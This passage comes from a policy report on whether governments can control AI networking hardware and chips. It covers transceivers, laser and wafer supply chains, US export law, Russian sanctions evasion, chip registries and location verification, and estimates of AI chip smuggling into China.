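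Governments used such findings to draw up the Common High Priority List, a set of 50 six-digit customs codes for goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. Traders put these international codes on their declarations. The list shows exporters, banks and customs officers which shipments deserve the closest attention, but it does not itself ban anything. The first tier contains four codes for integrated circuits. The second includes code 8517.62, for machines that receive, convert and transmit data, such as switches and routers.

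American customs officials also classify optical transceivers under 8517.62, along with home routers and wireless earphones. Networking parts have therefore been on a priority list for years, but trade statistics for that code don't separate AI cluster parts from earphones.

### What the trade data show

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so researchers rely on customs declarations from commercial databases and figures from its trading partners. Bilousova and colleagues estimated that Russia imported $8.8 billion of high-priority goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than in a comparable period before the controls. Imports of a broader group of components that matter to military production fell by about 29%. The researchers favour stricter sanctions, so they have some reason to stress the gaps, but they also report the declines.

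Trade moved to other routes, and companies in mainland China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates became important intermediaries. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Kazakhstan's exports of advanced semiconductors to Russia had risen from $12,000 in 2021 to $3.7 million in 2022. A 300-fold increase is easy to spot, but $3.7 million is about 0.04% of the $8.8 billion. A modest percentage increase through a large trading centre such as Hong Kong can involve far more goods and attract much less notice.

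The totals also don't show how prices changed. Economists at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found in 2025 that the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for the same kinds of goods sold elsewhere. The value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, so the average price roughly doubled.

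If prices rose by 50% over the same period as the 10% fall in spending, Russia would have received 40% fewer goods (0.9/1.5 = 0.6). This is only an illustration, because the two studies cover different periods and goods, and buyers may switch to better or worse versions of a product. Still, the controls probably reduced quantities by more than they reduced spending.

The controls largely stopped open sales by Western manufacturers to Russian customers, but Russia kept making missiles. RUSI researchers estimated that Russia built 420 Kh-101 cruise missiles in 2023, up from 56 in 2021. It had enough foreign chips to build the larger number, whether from stockpiles or new purchases.

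### Delay and cost as the aim

Defenders of the controls say that a control succeeds if it delays weapons, makes them more expensive or lowers their quality, and that a complete stop was never realistic. They argue that money paid to intermediaries can't be spent on more missiles, and that engineers who have to redesign a circuit around whatever chip they can get are not improving the weapon. Bergmann, Snegovaya and colleagues argued in *Out of Stock?* (2023), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that shortages of advanced foreign components were pushing Russia towards lower-quality substitutes.

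This may well be right, but it is hard to test because nobody knows how many missiles Russia would have built without the controls, and a government at war would have tried to expand production anyway. If any delay counts as success, some estimate of the delay is also needed, because otherwise no result could count as failure.

Higher prices alone are a weak deterrent when the part is a tiny share of the product's cost. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and contains $5,000 worth of foreign chips. If the price of the chips doubles, the missile costs 0.5% more. Delays can do more damage, because one missing chip may hold up an otherwise complete missile.

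Some of the clearest progress came from pressure on banks, which can refuse a suspicious customer without knowing where any particular chip is. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled significant payments for Russia's military industry, and many Chinese banks became more cautious. A US official told Reuters that shipments of high-priority goods to Russia through Hong Kong had fallen by more than a quarter in the first five months of 2024, compared with a year earlier. Other enforcement continued at the same time, so pressure on banks may not explain the whole fall.

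### How AI networking compares

A missile programme and an AI cluster need similar numbers of parts. A year's production of 420 missiles would take 42,000 foreign chips if each missile contained 100, and a cluster of 10,000 AI chips needs 20,000 to 60,000 transceivers. But a missile factory can use chips as they arrive in small batches, whereas the owner of a cluster wants thousands of compatible transceivers within a few months. That makes the cluster order more conspicuous, at least if one seller handles much of it. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need at least ten times as many transceivers, which would be even harder to hide.

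Transceivers also cost more than most of the chips in Russian weapons, many of which sell for a few dollars, but price would deter a cluster's buyer almost as little as it deterred Russia. The transceivers for a 10,000-chip cluster cost perhaps $10 million to $30 million, out of a total of about $620 million. Paying an 87% premium for them, as Russia did for its chips, would raise the total by 1.4% to 4.2%.

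Delay would hurt the owner more. If the AI chips cost $400 million and lose their value evenly over five years, each month of waiting costs about $6.7 million, and three months cost $20 million, as much as the transceivers. The defenders' argument is therefore stronger for AI networking than it looks from the prices alone, provided that the control causes a wait. Russia had to find new routes for the foreign chips it depended on, whereas a Chinese buyer can order transceivers at home.

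How much a manufacturer knows about who ends up with its products depends on whether it sells directly or through distributors. In 2024 a US Senate subcommittee investigated four American chip makers whose products kept turning up in Russian weapons, and criticised them for doing too little to audit the distributors that resold their chips. Module makers that sell through distributors would likewise know less about where their products end up than those that sell directly to large cloud companies.

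If investigators did recover a diverted transceiver, it would be easier to trace than a typical chip found in a missile. A transceiver has its own serial number, which the maker could use to look up the first buyer. Small chips often carry only a part number and a date or batch code, so the maker may be able to identify the distributors that received the batch but not the buyer of the individual chip.

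But investigators would first have to find the transceivers, and those in an undeclared cluster stay inside its owner's building. By contrast, investigators know about the chips in Russian missiles because the missiles come down in Ukraine, where people can collect the wreckage and read the markings. The FCC can buy a dashboard camera in a shop and open it.

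## Could governments control the scarce inputs instead?

Dozens of companies can sell a finished transceiver, but only a handful make some of the parts inside it. A government could try to count or license those parts before assemblers build them into millions of modules. It would first need to know how many companies make them, how soon others could start, and whether its laws apply to parts made abroad.

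### Signal processors and lasers

The digital signal processor cleans up the signal after it crosses the switch's circuit board. Two American companies, Marvell and Broadcom, design most of the processors for the fastest modules, and TSMC manufactures the newest ones. Marvell owes much of its position to its purchase of Inphi, which *Marvell's DSP Dilemma* (Patel, 2023) described as the leader in this type of processor. A newcomer needs years of experience with very fast mixed analogue and digital circuits, manufacturing capacity at an advanced factory, and customers willing to test its processors.

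A conventional module contains one signal processor, so a regulator could use the chip designers' sales records to estimate how many fast modules the world's assemblers could build. TrendForce forecast in late 2025 that shipments of modules rated at 800 gigabits per second or more would rise from 24 million in 2025 to almost 63 million in 2026. The regulator could account for most of these by asking a few chip designers instead of dozens of module makers.

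But some modules have no signal processor. In linear pluggable optics, the switch chip cleans up the signal instead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges* (2026), such a module draws about 7 to 8.5 watts per 800-gigabit port, compared with 14 to 17 watts for a conventional one. It has a shorter reach and works less reliably with other makers' equipment, but a buyer who couldn't get signal processors might well accept those drawbacks.

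Lasers offer a similar choice. An electro-absorption modulated laser, or EML, produces the light and encodes the data on it in a single chip. TrendForce names five suppliers: Lumentum, Coherent and Broadcom in the United States, and Mitsubishi and Sumitomo in Japan. NVIDIA reserved so much of their output that other customers faced waits until 2027 or later. Many of those customers turned to continuous-wave lasers, which supply steady light while a separate silicon chip encodes the data. These lasers are easier to make and have more suppliers, including Chinese companies such as Yuanjie Semiconductor. One laser can also serve several lanes of a module, so each module needs fewer lasers.

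The shortage shows how buyers might respond to a control on EMLs. They switched to designs that use continuous-wave lasers, but this only partly solved the problem, because suppliers of those lasers are now running short of capacity too. These suppliers have to wait for production equipment and put each new laser through long reliability tests.

### The wafer and the metal

Both kinds of laser start from a wafer of indium phosphide, a crystal that emits light efficiently, because silicon gives off energy mostly as heat. Tom's Hardware's *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* reports that Japan's Sumitomo Electric and the American company AXT make almost 80% of these wafers, and Japan's JX Advanced Metals about another 10%. Global Semi Research, an industry newsletter, puts Sumitomo's share at 42% and AXT's at 36%. With these shares, the wafer market scores about 3,200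 on the concentration measure that competition authorities use, compared with around 1,400 for finished modules.

New suppliers can't enter quickly. Large crystals with few defects are hard to grow, laser makers take a long time to approve a new source, and new capacity can take years to build. Lumentum's indium phosphide factories fell behind demand in 2026 despite rapid expansion. NVIDIA has invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent and secured rights to future capacity. Coherent will make lasers on six-inch indium phosphide wafers at a new plant in Texas, according to World Journal's *輝達光通訊夥伴CPO量產如期推進 粉碎市場傳聞*.

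Only a few companies need to report wafer sales, but a very small leak would matter. Suppose each laser takes up a quarter of a square millimetre and half of the lasers on a wafer work. A three-inch wafer then yields about 9,000 lasers. With eight lasers per module, the 20,000 to 60,000 transceivers in a 10,000-chip cluster would need 18 to 53 wafers. Real yields may be lower. On the same assumptions, 63 million modules would need about 56,000 wafers, while Global Semi Research expects new demand of 100,000 to 200,000 wafers in 2026. Even if the cluster needed four times as many wafers, it would need about 200 at most.

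World totals are too imprecise to reveal a gap of 200 wafers. Global Semi Research says published estimates range from 600,000 to 1.5 million wafers a year, partly because analysts mix physical wafers with two-inch and three-inch equivalents and include orders for safety stock. A regulator would need each maker's records by wafer size, as well as records from the laser factories, since a wafer is useless to anyone who can't turn it into lasers.

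Further up the chain, China refines about 70% of the world's indium, a by-product of zinc, but wafers use very little of the metal. A three-inch wafer contains roughly 10 grams, so 200,000 wafers contain about two tonnes. The world refines around 1,000 tonnes a year, mostly for display screens, and about 300 tonnes of that comes from outside China. Even if crystal growers lost nine-tenths of their indium, those 300 tonnes would be 15 times what they needed. The quantity of indium is therefore not the main obstacle, although the metal has to be extremely pure and fewer companies can purify it to that standard.

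### The switch chip may be the best candidate

Only a few companies design the fastest Ethernet switch chips, and they rely heavily on TSMC to make them. Buyers also find it hard to substitute slower chips, because the size of a network depends strongly on the number of ports per switch.

A switch chip that handles 51.2 terabits a second can run 64 ports of 800 gigabits a second. A three-layer fat-tree network built from switches with *k* ports can connect *k*³/4 AI chips, so 64-port switches can connect 65,536. A switch chip with a quarter of that capacity has only 16 ports at the same speed, which limits the network to 1,024 AI chips.

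The buyer can get around this by running the slower chip as 64 ports of 200 gigabits and building four separate networks, with every AI chip connected to all four. Together the networks again serve 65,536 AI chips at 800 gigabits each, but with 20,480 switches instead of 5,120. DeepSeek's eight planes follow the same principle. Denying a buyer the fast chip would therefore add serious costs, by roughly quadrupling the number of switches and much of their power and maintenance, but it wouldn't prevent the buyer from building the cluster.

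The United States already has some control over the manufacture of Chinese switch chips. Since January 2025, BIS has told advanced chip factories to presume that certain processors from unapproved designers are controlled AI chips. The factory or packager can overcome this presumption in several ways, such as by attesting that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. NVIDIA's Spectrum-4 switch chip has about 100 billion. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule of November 2026 keeps designers based outside a group of approved countries from qualifying as "authorized". These rules would probably apply to a Chinese company that wanted TSMC to make a large switch chip, even though BIS wrote them for AI chips.

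### Does China lead at both ends of the chain?

Quinn claims that Chinese firms lead in modules and materials but depend on the West for the stages in between. Comparing who makes each input tests this claim.

| Input | Leading makers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Finished module | Innolight, Coherent, Eoptolink | leads |
| Signal processor for fast modules | Marvell, Broadcom | depends on imports |
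| EML | Lumentum, Coherent, Broadcom, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo | depends on imports |
| Continuous-wave laser | a wider group | has domestic makers |
| Indium phosphide wafer | Sumitomo Electric, AXT, JX | hosts most of AXT's production |
| Refined indium | zinc refiners in several countries | about 70% of output |
| Fast switch chip | Broadcom, NVIDIA, Cisco, Marvell | designs its own but lacks the best factories |

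The claim holds up well for modules and fast signal processors. "Western" describes the middle of the chain only loosely, though, because Japanese companies make many of the lasers and wafers and a Taiwanese company makes the most advanced chips. To control this part of the chain, the United States would need help from the Japanese and Taiwanese governments or would have to claim authority over goods made in those countries.

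The case for Western controls on scarce inputs is weakest for indium phosphide wafers. AXT is an American company, but it makes most of its indium phosphide in China through a subsidiary, Beijing Tongmei. China already hosts perhaps a third of world production, so a Western ban on selling it wafers would do little, while China can block exports of the wafers made there.

### How US law applies to goods made abroad

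US export rules can apply to an item that no American company has made, sold or shipped. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) sets out several ways this can happen. An item meets the basic test if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if a factory makes it with essential equipment that is itself such a product. BIS counts testing equipment as essential. Chip and optics factories around the world use American design software, production tools or testers, so many of their goods meet at least the basic test.

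Passing that test is not enough, because each version of the rule also has a condition about the destination, the buyer or the use. One version applies when the seller knows that a company marked with "footnote 1" on the Entity List, such as Huawei, is a party to the sale or will use the item in its products. Another concerns supercomputers in China and certain other countries. The version for advanced computing covers AI chips, systems containing them and several related classes, but none of these include ordinary transceivers. When a version applies, the exporter still has to work out whether the sale needs a licence.

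American parts inside a foreign product can also bring it under US law. BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* (2025) generally exempts a foreign-made product if no more than 25% of its value is controlled US-origin content, or 10% for the most heavily sanctioned countries. (*De minimis* means too small to matter.) But BIS counts a part only if sending it to the same destination on its own would require a licence. BIS ignores restrictions on particular buyers and uses when deciding this, and it doesn't count American technology that a foreign company used to design or make the product.

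### A module from Thailand

Suppose a Chinese company's factory in Thailand assembles an 800-gigabit module that sells for $600. The module contains a laser made in Japan and a signal processor designed by an American company and made by TSMC in Taiwan.

The American design does not make the signal processor US-origin content. A processor made in a US factory would be US-origin, but an ordinary one generally needs no licence for export to a civilian buyer in China. The controlled US content is zero in either case, so the 25% rule does not bring the module under US law.

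The foreign direct product rules may still apply. If the Thai factory tests its modules on American equipment of a listed type, the modules may meet the rules' first condition. Whether the rules apply then depends on the buyer.

| Where the module goes | US export licence? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company | no | it is an import |
| An unlisted Chinese company's ordinary data centre | probably not | no restricted buyer or use |
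| Huawei | yes, if the factory uses listed US technology or equipment | the buyer, and what the seller knows |
| A supercomputer in China | yes, on the same condition | the use, and what the seller knows |
| China, inside a rack of controlled AI chips | yes | the AI chips |

The Japanese laser doesn't change these answers unless the laser itself involves US technology. Japan can separately require a licence to export the laser to Thailand, but it would then have to decide how closely to track the finished module.

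BIS could extend its reach by requiring a licence to export signal processors to China. A US-origin processor costing $120 would make up 20% of the value of a $600 module, still below the limit. If the module's price later fell to $450 while the processor's stayed the same, the share would rise to nearly 27% and the module would come under US law. Exporters would have to redo this calculation as prices changed.

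BIS has already removed the minimum for some other goods. In December 2024 it extended its authority to certain foreign chip-making machines bound for China if they contained even one US chip. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that BIS told exporters to presume that every such machine contains one. A similar rule for transceivers would cover much of the world market, including modules sold between companies in two allied countries, unless BIS limited it by destination.

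BIS could also put the assembler's Chinese parent on the Entity List. American suppliers would then need a licence to sell the parent signal processors, but the Thai subsidiary could keep buying them, because a listing does not automatically extend to a separate company. BIS's Affiliates Rule, which is suspended until 10 January 2027, would extend the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries in which listed companies own at least 50%. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the stakes are added together, so two listed companies with 30% and 20% would be enough.

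### Foreign availability and the Wassenaar Arrangement

A control is hard to justify if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. US regulations treat an item as having foreign availability when a country can actually obtain it from a non-US source, including its own industry, in comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Such a finding can lead BIS to lift a control, although the government may keep it for national security reasons.

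China can clearly meet this test for transceivers. For EMLs, the alternatives to American makers are Mitsubishi and Sumitomo, so a US control would work only if Japan joined it or the foreign direct product rules covered the Japanese lasers. The fastest signal processors are the hardest to get from foreign suppliers, so they are the most plausible target inside a module.

Governments usually agree on joint controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members agree on control lists by consensus, then each government writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Any member, including Russia, can therefore block a new entry. China and Taiwan are not members, so even a unanimous decision would not bind Taiwan, where TSMC is based. The process is also slow, usually running on a yearly cycle, while the fastest module on the market is replaced every two or three years.

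A smaller group can act without waiting for consensus. In July 2023 Japan added advanced chip-making equipment to its national list, and BIS exempts certain lithography machines from one of its rules if the exporting country controls their export. Controls by the United States, Japan and Taiwan could cover most fast signal processors, EMLs and switch chips. Three governments are much easier to coordinate than about 40, but Japanese and Taiwanese companies would have to give up sales in a market where their governments may see less danger than Washington does.

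### Who would feel an input control first?

A licence requirement on signal processors would be easier to enforce than one on modules, because few companies design the processors and their largest customers are well known. It would also apply early in production, before the processors reach distributors and resellers. It could take effect quickly, since a Chinese module maker can't design and qualify a replacement for the newest processor in a few months.

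Chinese module makers sell most of their fastest products to American cloud companies. If the United States cut off Innolight's supply of signal processors, American data centres would run out of modules before a hidden cluster in China did. Li (2026), in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out*, fears the same kind of shortage from the draft US import ban.

BIS could avoid this by allowing the sale on condition that the finished modules go only to approved customers. It would then have to check where each module went, which is the original tracking problem with fewer companies to question. Innolight could plausibly record where its modules go, at least for its large direct customers.

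A control would also give Chinese companies a guaranteed market for their own parts. Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity* (2026) describes a production line in Wuxi that began making six-inch photonic wafers in volume in 2025. The line mainly uses lithium niobate, which can encode data on light but cannot produce the light, so it cannot replace indium phosphide lasers. Still, the line shows that China was investing in alternatives before any US rule on transceiver inputs. It is unclear how much a new control would speed this up, because the worldwide shortage already gives manufacturers a strong reason to expand.

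### China's licences for indium phosphide

China began to require export licences for indium phosphide in February 2025. Silicon Semiconductor's *Shifting supply chains in the era of photonics* gives the date as April, perhaps because China imposed controls on seven rare earths that month. Slow licensing can have a similar effect to a ban. Borecraft's blog post *China’s InP export trickle leaves the AI optics bottleneck intact* reports that AXT got its first permit only in late June 2025 and was still working through a backlog.

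Borecraft also reports that the price of a six-inch wafer rose from about $1,400 to $5,000 after the controls began, though shortages from the AI boom surely explain part of the increase. The increase adds little to the price of a module. A six-inch wafer has four times the area of a three-inch one, so it would yield about 36,000 lasers on the assumptions above. The extra $3,600 comes to 10 cents per laser, or 80 cents for a module with eight. Waiting months for a permit is much more damaging, because laser factories can't make up for missing wafers by paying more for the ones they have.

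In December 2024, China separately banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Gallium goes into short-range lasers, and germanium into optical fibre and some light detectors. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) calls the ban retaliation for US chip controls and cites estimates that China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025. China suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. General licensing requirements and a ban on exports to US military users remain in place, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The suspension does not cover the licences for indium phosphide.

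China has already used restrictions on rare earths to win a change in US export rules. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending those restrictions. A US control on signal processors would invite a similar response, and China could restrict the wafers that Lumentum and Coherent need. Both sides would then be short of modules. The United States might suffer more at first, because it is building far more AI clusters that need the fastest links.

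### Fewer and larger parts with co-packaged optics

Co-packaged optics could make the inputs easier to count. In an ordinary switch, the signal travels 15 to 30 centimetres across a circuit board to a transceiver at the front. In a co-packaged switch, an optical engine, which converts signals between electricity and light, sits millimetres from the switch chip. The signal hardly degrades over that distance, so the signal processor is no longer needed. According to NVIDIA, co-packaging cuts the power for a 1.6-terabit link from around 30 watts to 9.

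In the 64-port network for 65,536 AI chips, 327,680 of the 393,216 transceivers plug into switches and the other 65,536 plug into the AI chips' network cards. Co-packaged optics would replace all the transceivers in the switches. If each separate laser module served eight ports, the 5,120 switches would need 40,960 modules. An inspector could count the switches and laser modules, and would then have only the network cards' transceivers left to check. The switches are also large, expensive and hard to take apart, and very few companies make them.

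The drawback for operators is that one faulty engine can ruin the whole assembly, because manufacturers solder the engines next to the switch chip and the heat needed to remove one would damage its neighbours. In a June 2026 note that Tom's Hardware describes, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis considered a package with 32 engines, each with a 95% chance of being attached successfully. Only about 19% of the finished packages would work (0.95³²). Tom's Hardware also reports Global Semi Research's objection that the calculation ignores early testing and the spare engines in NVIDIA's design. Results from Meta suggest that co-packaged links may fail less often than plug-in ones once in use.

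Deployment in 2026 was still small. In July, TrendForce said NVIDIA had begun shipping its newest co-packaged Ethernet switch to some partners, while Broadcom continued limited shipments of a 51.2-terabit model (UDN, *CPO交換器正式跨入量產 輝達、博通小量出貨但三大瓶頸浮現*). TrendForce expects volumes to grow in 2027 and 2028, but sees bottlenecks in optical engine yield, silicon photonics factories and advanced packaging, which AI chips also need. In August, Coherent expected its first revenue from co-packaged links between racks in the second half of 2026, according to World Journal. Lumentum expected volume shipments for the denser links between AI chips to begin in late 2027, with the first customer deployments in 2028.

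Those denser links would come as part of the AI system. World Journal describes a planned NVIDIA system that joins eight racks of 72 GPUs through co-packaged optics. A licence for the 576 GPUs would therefore cover the optical links too.

Operators may prefer near-packaged optics, a compromise that keeps more parts separate. It puts the optical engine close to the switch chip but in a socket, so a technician can replace it. Six connector and optics companies have formed a group to standardise that socket, which could again let many makers sell interchangeable parts. Each engine would still carry more data than one of today's modules. A 3.2-terabit engine like the one Broadcom showed in March 2026 carries as much as four 800-gigabit modules.

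A rule covering only co-packaged switches would also leave older technology available. TrendForce forecasts that co-packaged optics will reach a 35% share by 2030, which implies that plug-in modules would still supply most optical links. A buyer shut out of the new switches could keep using plug-in modules, though they use more power. Co-packaged optics could therefore make new American and allied clusters much easier to account for but do little to limit a Chinese cluster built from domestic modules.

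## Does tracking the AI chips themselves avoid the problem?

A transceiver helps an AI developer only if the developer has chips to connect. A government that could reliably limit a developer's AI chips would therefore not need to count the developer's switches or cables. The chips also cost far more than the parts that link them, and fewer companies make the chips.

### The smaller of two numbers

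Suppose a developer has *C* identical AI chips, each performing *a* operations per second, and enough networking hardware to link *L* chips at the speed training requires. The compute available for one training run is at most *a* × min(*C*, *L*).

A developer with 10,000 chips and links for 100,000 can use 10,000 chips. More transceivers would add nothing, and losing half of them would cost nothing. A government that holds *C* at 10,000 can ignore *L*, and one that holds *L* at 10,000 can ignore *C*, so it makes sense to control whichever is easier. (The formula simplifies by treating a link as either fast enough or useless.)

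The argument needs a reliable limit on *C*. If licences allow 10,000 chips and smugglers bring in another 50,000, the developer has 60,000. A limit on links could still help, but only if it held the developer below 60,000 chips. That looks unlikely for China. A cluster of 140,000 smuggled chips would need 280,000 to 840,000 transceivers, and Chinese makers that don't export to North America may be able to produce about nine million a year.

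*C* also has to include rented chips. A Chinese developer can use a data centre in Malaysia without importing anything, and even a perfect record of chip locations would show nothing wrong. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such rentals on 16 November.

Limiting the best chips does little if weaker ones are good enough. *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes large general-purpose models from specialised ones. The large models took thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips to train. Leading models for tasks such as writing code or navigating a robot took tens to hundreds, and developers could train many of them fairly cheaply on uncontrolled gaming GPUs. Controlling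 networking hardware would not help either, because a hundred chips need very little of it.

The argument is also weaker if a developer can make up for slow chips by linking more of them. If each chip is a third as fast, the developer needs three times as many chips and at least three times as many links. Huawei builds its largest systems this way.

### From the factory to the register

Tracking would start at the factories that make the chips. Shavit counts fewer than two dozen worldwide that could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Inspectors could monitor their production lines, for instance with continuous video of key machines, and spot new factories by following sales of lithography equipment. The factories send their wafers to other companies, which cut them into dies (the bare pieces of silicon) and package the dies as finished chips. More companies do this work than make the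 wafers, so every shipment would need secure transport and a record of who holds it. The last recorded holder would be responsible for anything that went missing.

A chip-owner directory would link each chip's permanent ID to its final owner, who would have to report any resale or damage. Inspectors would choose chips at random and check that the listed owners still had them. An owner who didn't want inspectors in the data centre could send the servers to a neutral site. Shavit would exempt individuals who buy a few chips, as long as such purchases remain a small part of the total.

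*Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes registering factories and data centres too. It also proposes that an independent body test a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in a thousand, for signs of tampering. If someone had altered 1,000 chips, testing at that rate would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

None of this covers chips that companies have already sold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers new production much easier to track than existing chips, and points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records. Most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which makes tracking easier, but a developer with enough unrecorded chips could still carry out a large training run.

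### Locating a chip by signal delay

A directory records where a chip should be. A server at a known location can check this remotely by sending the chip a random number to sign and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server were in Singapore, that would rule out mainland China.

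A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server but can't make the reply travel faster than light, so a delay can only make the chip look further from the server than it is. Network congestion also delays replies, so a slow reply is weak evidence of smuggling. Timing the chip's replies to several servers in different places can narrow down its location.

A thief who extracted the chip's secret signing key could answer the server from a computer near it while the chip was somewhere else. A simpler way to cheat is to disconnect the chip from the internet. The server operator would then know which chip had stopped responding and who last owned it, but not where it was.

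Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. His 2026 taxonomy rates this and other measures on a four-point scale. A measure is "currently deployable" if working prototypes or products exist, "near-term" if building it requires no fundamental research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if nobody has a clear way to build it.

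| Measure | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | currently deployable |
| Physical inspection | currently deployable |
| Analysis of trade data | currently deployable |
| Chip registry | near-term |
| Location checks by software and signal delay | near-term |
| Location checks with strong protection against tampering | requires R&D |
| Counters on the chip that measure its total computation | requires R&D |
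| Remote disabling of a chip | requires R&D; politically speculative |

The ratings describe whether a measure is ready to use, not how well it works. Export controls get the top rating even though Ansari acknowledges smuggling through third countries. He cites an estimate that computation counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to be in enough chips.

### NVIDIA's location tool

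Software location checks have moved on since Ansari published his ratings in April 2026. NVIDIA made its Fleet Intelligence tool generally available in May. On 30 November it said it would require the tool at neoclouds outside the United States, as Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports. (Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.)

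According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs an open-source program that sends operating data from its servers to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. The tool works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can use it to prove their identity cryptographically. The Hopper generation includes the H100, the chip that appears most often in reports of smuggling. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool also uses communication delays to assess location.

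Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that NVIDIA's location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not necessarily from Johor, the Malaysian data-centre hub across the strait.

The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of what NVIDIA sells in a year. NVIDIA also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply. NVIDIA also has not said when the requirement will start. The tool should help honest companies show BIS that they still have their chips, but a company planning to divert chips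 has a strong incentive to buy them through someone who isn't a neocloud.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Congress may soon require some form of checking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the last congressional leader whose consent the act needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

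The Chip Security Act is looser than some descriptions suggest. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a congressional press release, says the act mandates location verification. But the March text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Department choose from several kinds of "chip security mechanism", including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement on exported chips. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) adds that companies might be able to count existing security practices toward the requirement, and that the department could waive parts of the rules to protect American competitiveness.

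Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections don't have to be random, so an owner could prepare for a visit. The objection is sound, but the department could address it by writing rules that require inspections at short notice.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA staff had told him privately that they could track the chips, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not comment on Foster's account. Its announcement two weeks later makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible, at least when a rough location is enough and the chips' owner cooperates.

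### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a CNAS working paper. It estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Those chips would account for 1% to 40% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

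The range is wide because nobody has counted the smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist built a probabilistic model that extrapolates from cases reported in the press and allows for doubts about those reports. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among the listings that gave a stock figure, those for servers averaged about 1,200 GPUs and those for separate cards about 400, which together imply around 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several brokers may well have advertised the same servers. Elsewhere in the paper they write that the evidence strongly suggests at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, but a range that starts at 10,000 doesn't justify that much confidence.

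Even the low end matters for some purposes. One smuggler reportedly handled an order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3. Running at 40% of their rated speed, the 2,400 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about four months, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

Criminal cases since then have involved larger sums:

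- In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million that may have contained NVIDIA chips.
- In November 2025 US prosecutors announced charges over shipments to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They said about 400 A100s had reached China before agents stopped later shipments.
- In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.
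- In March 2026 it charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged scheme to send AI chips worth billions of dollars to China.
- In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major NVIDIA customer, on the Entity List with six other companies from Southeast Asia. Its agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025.

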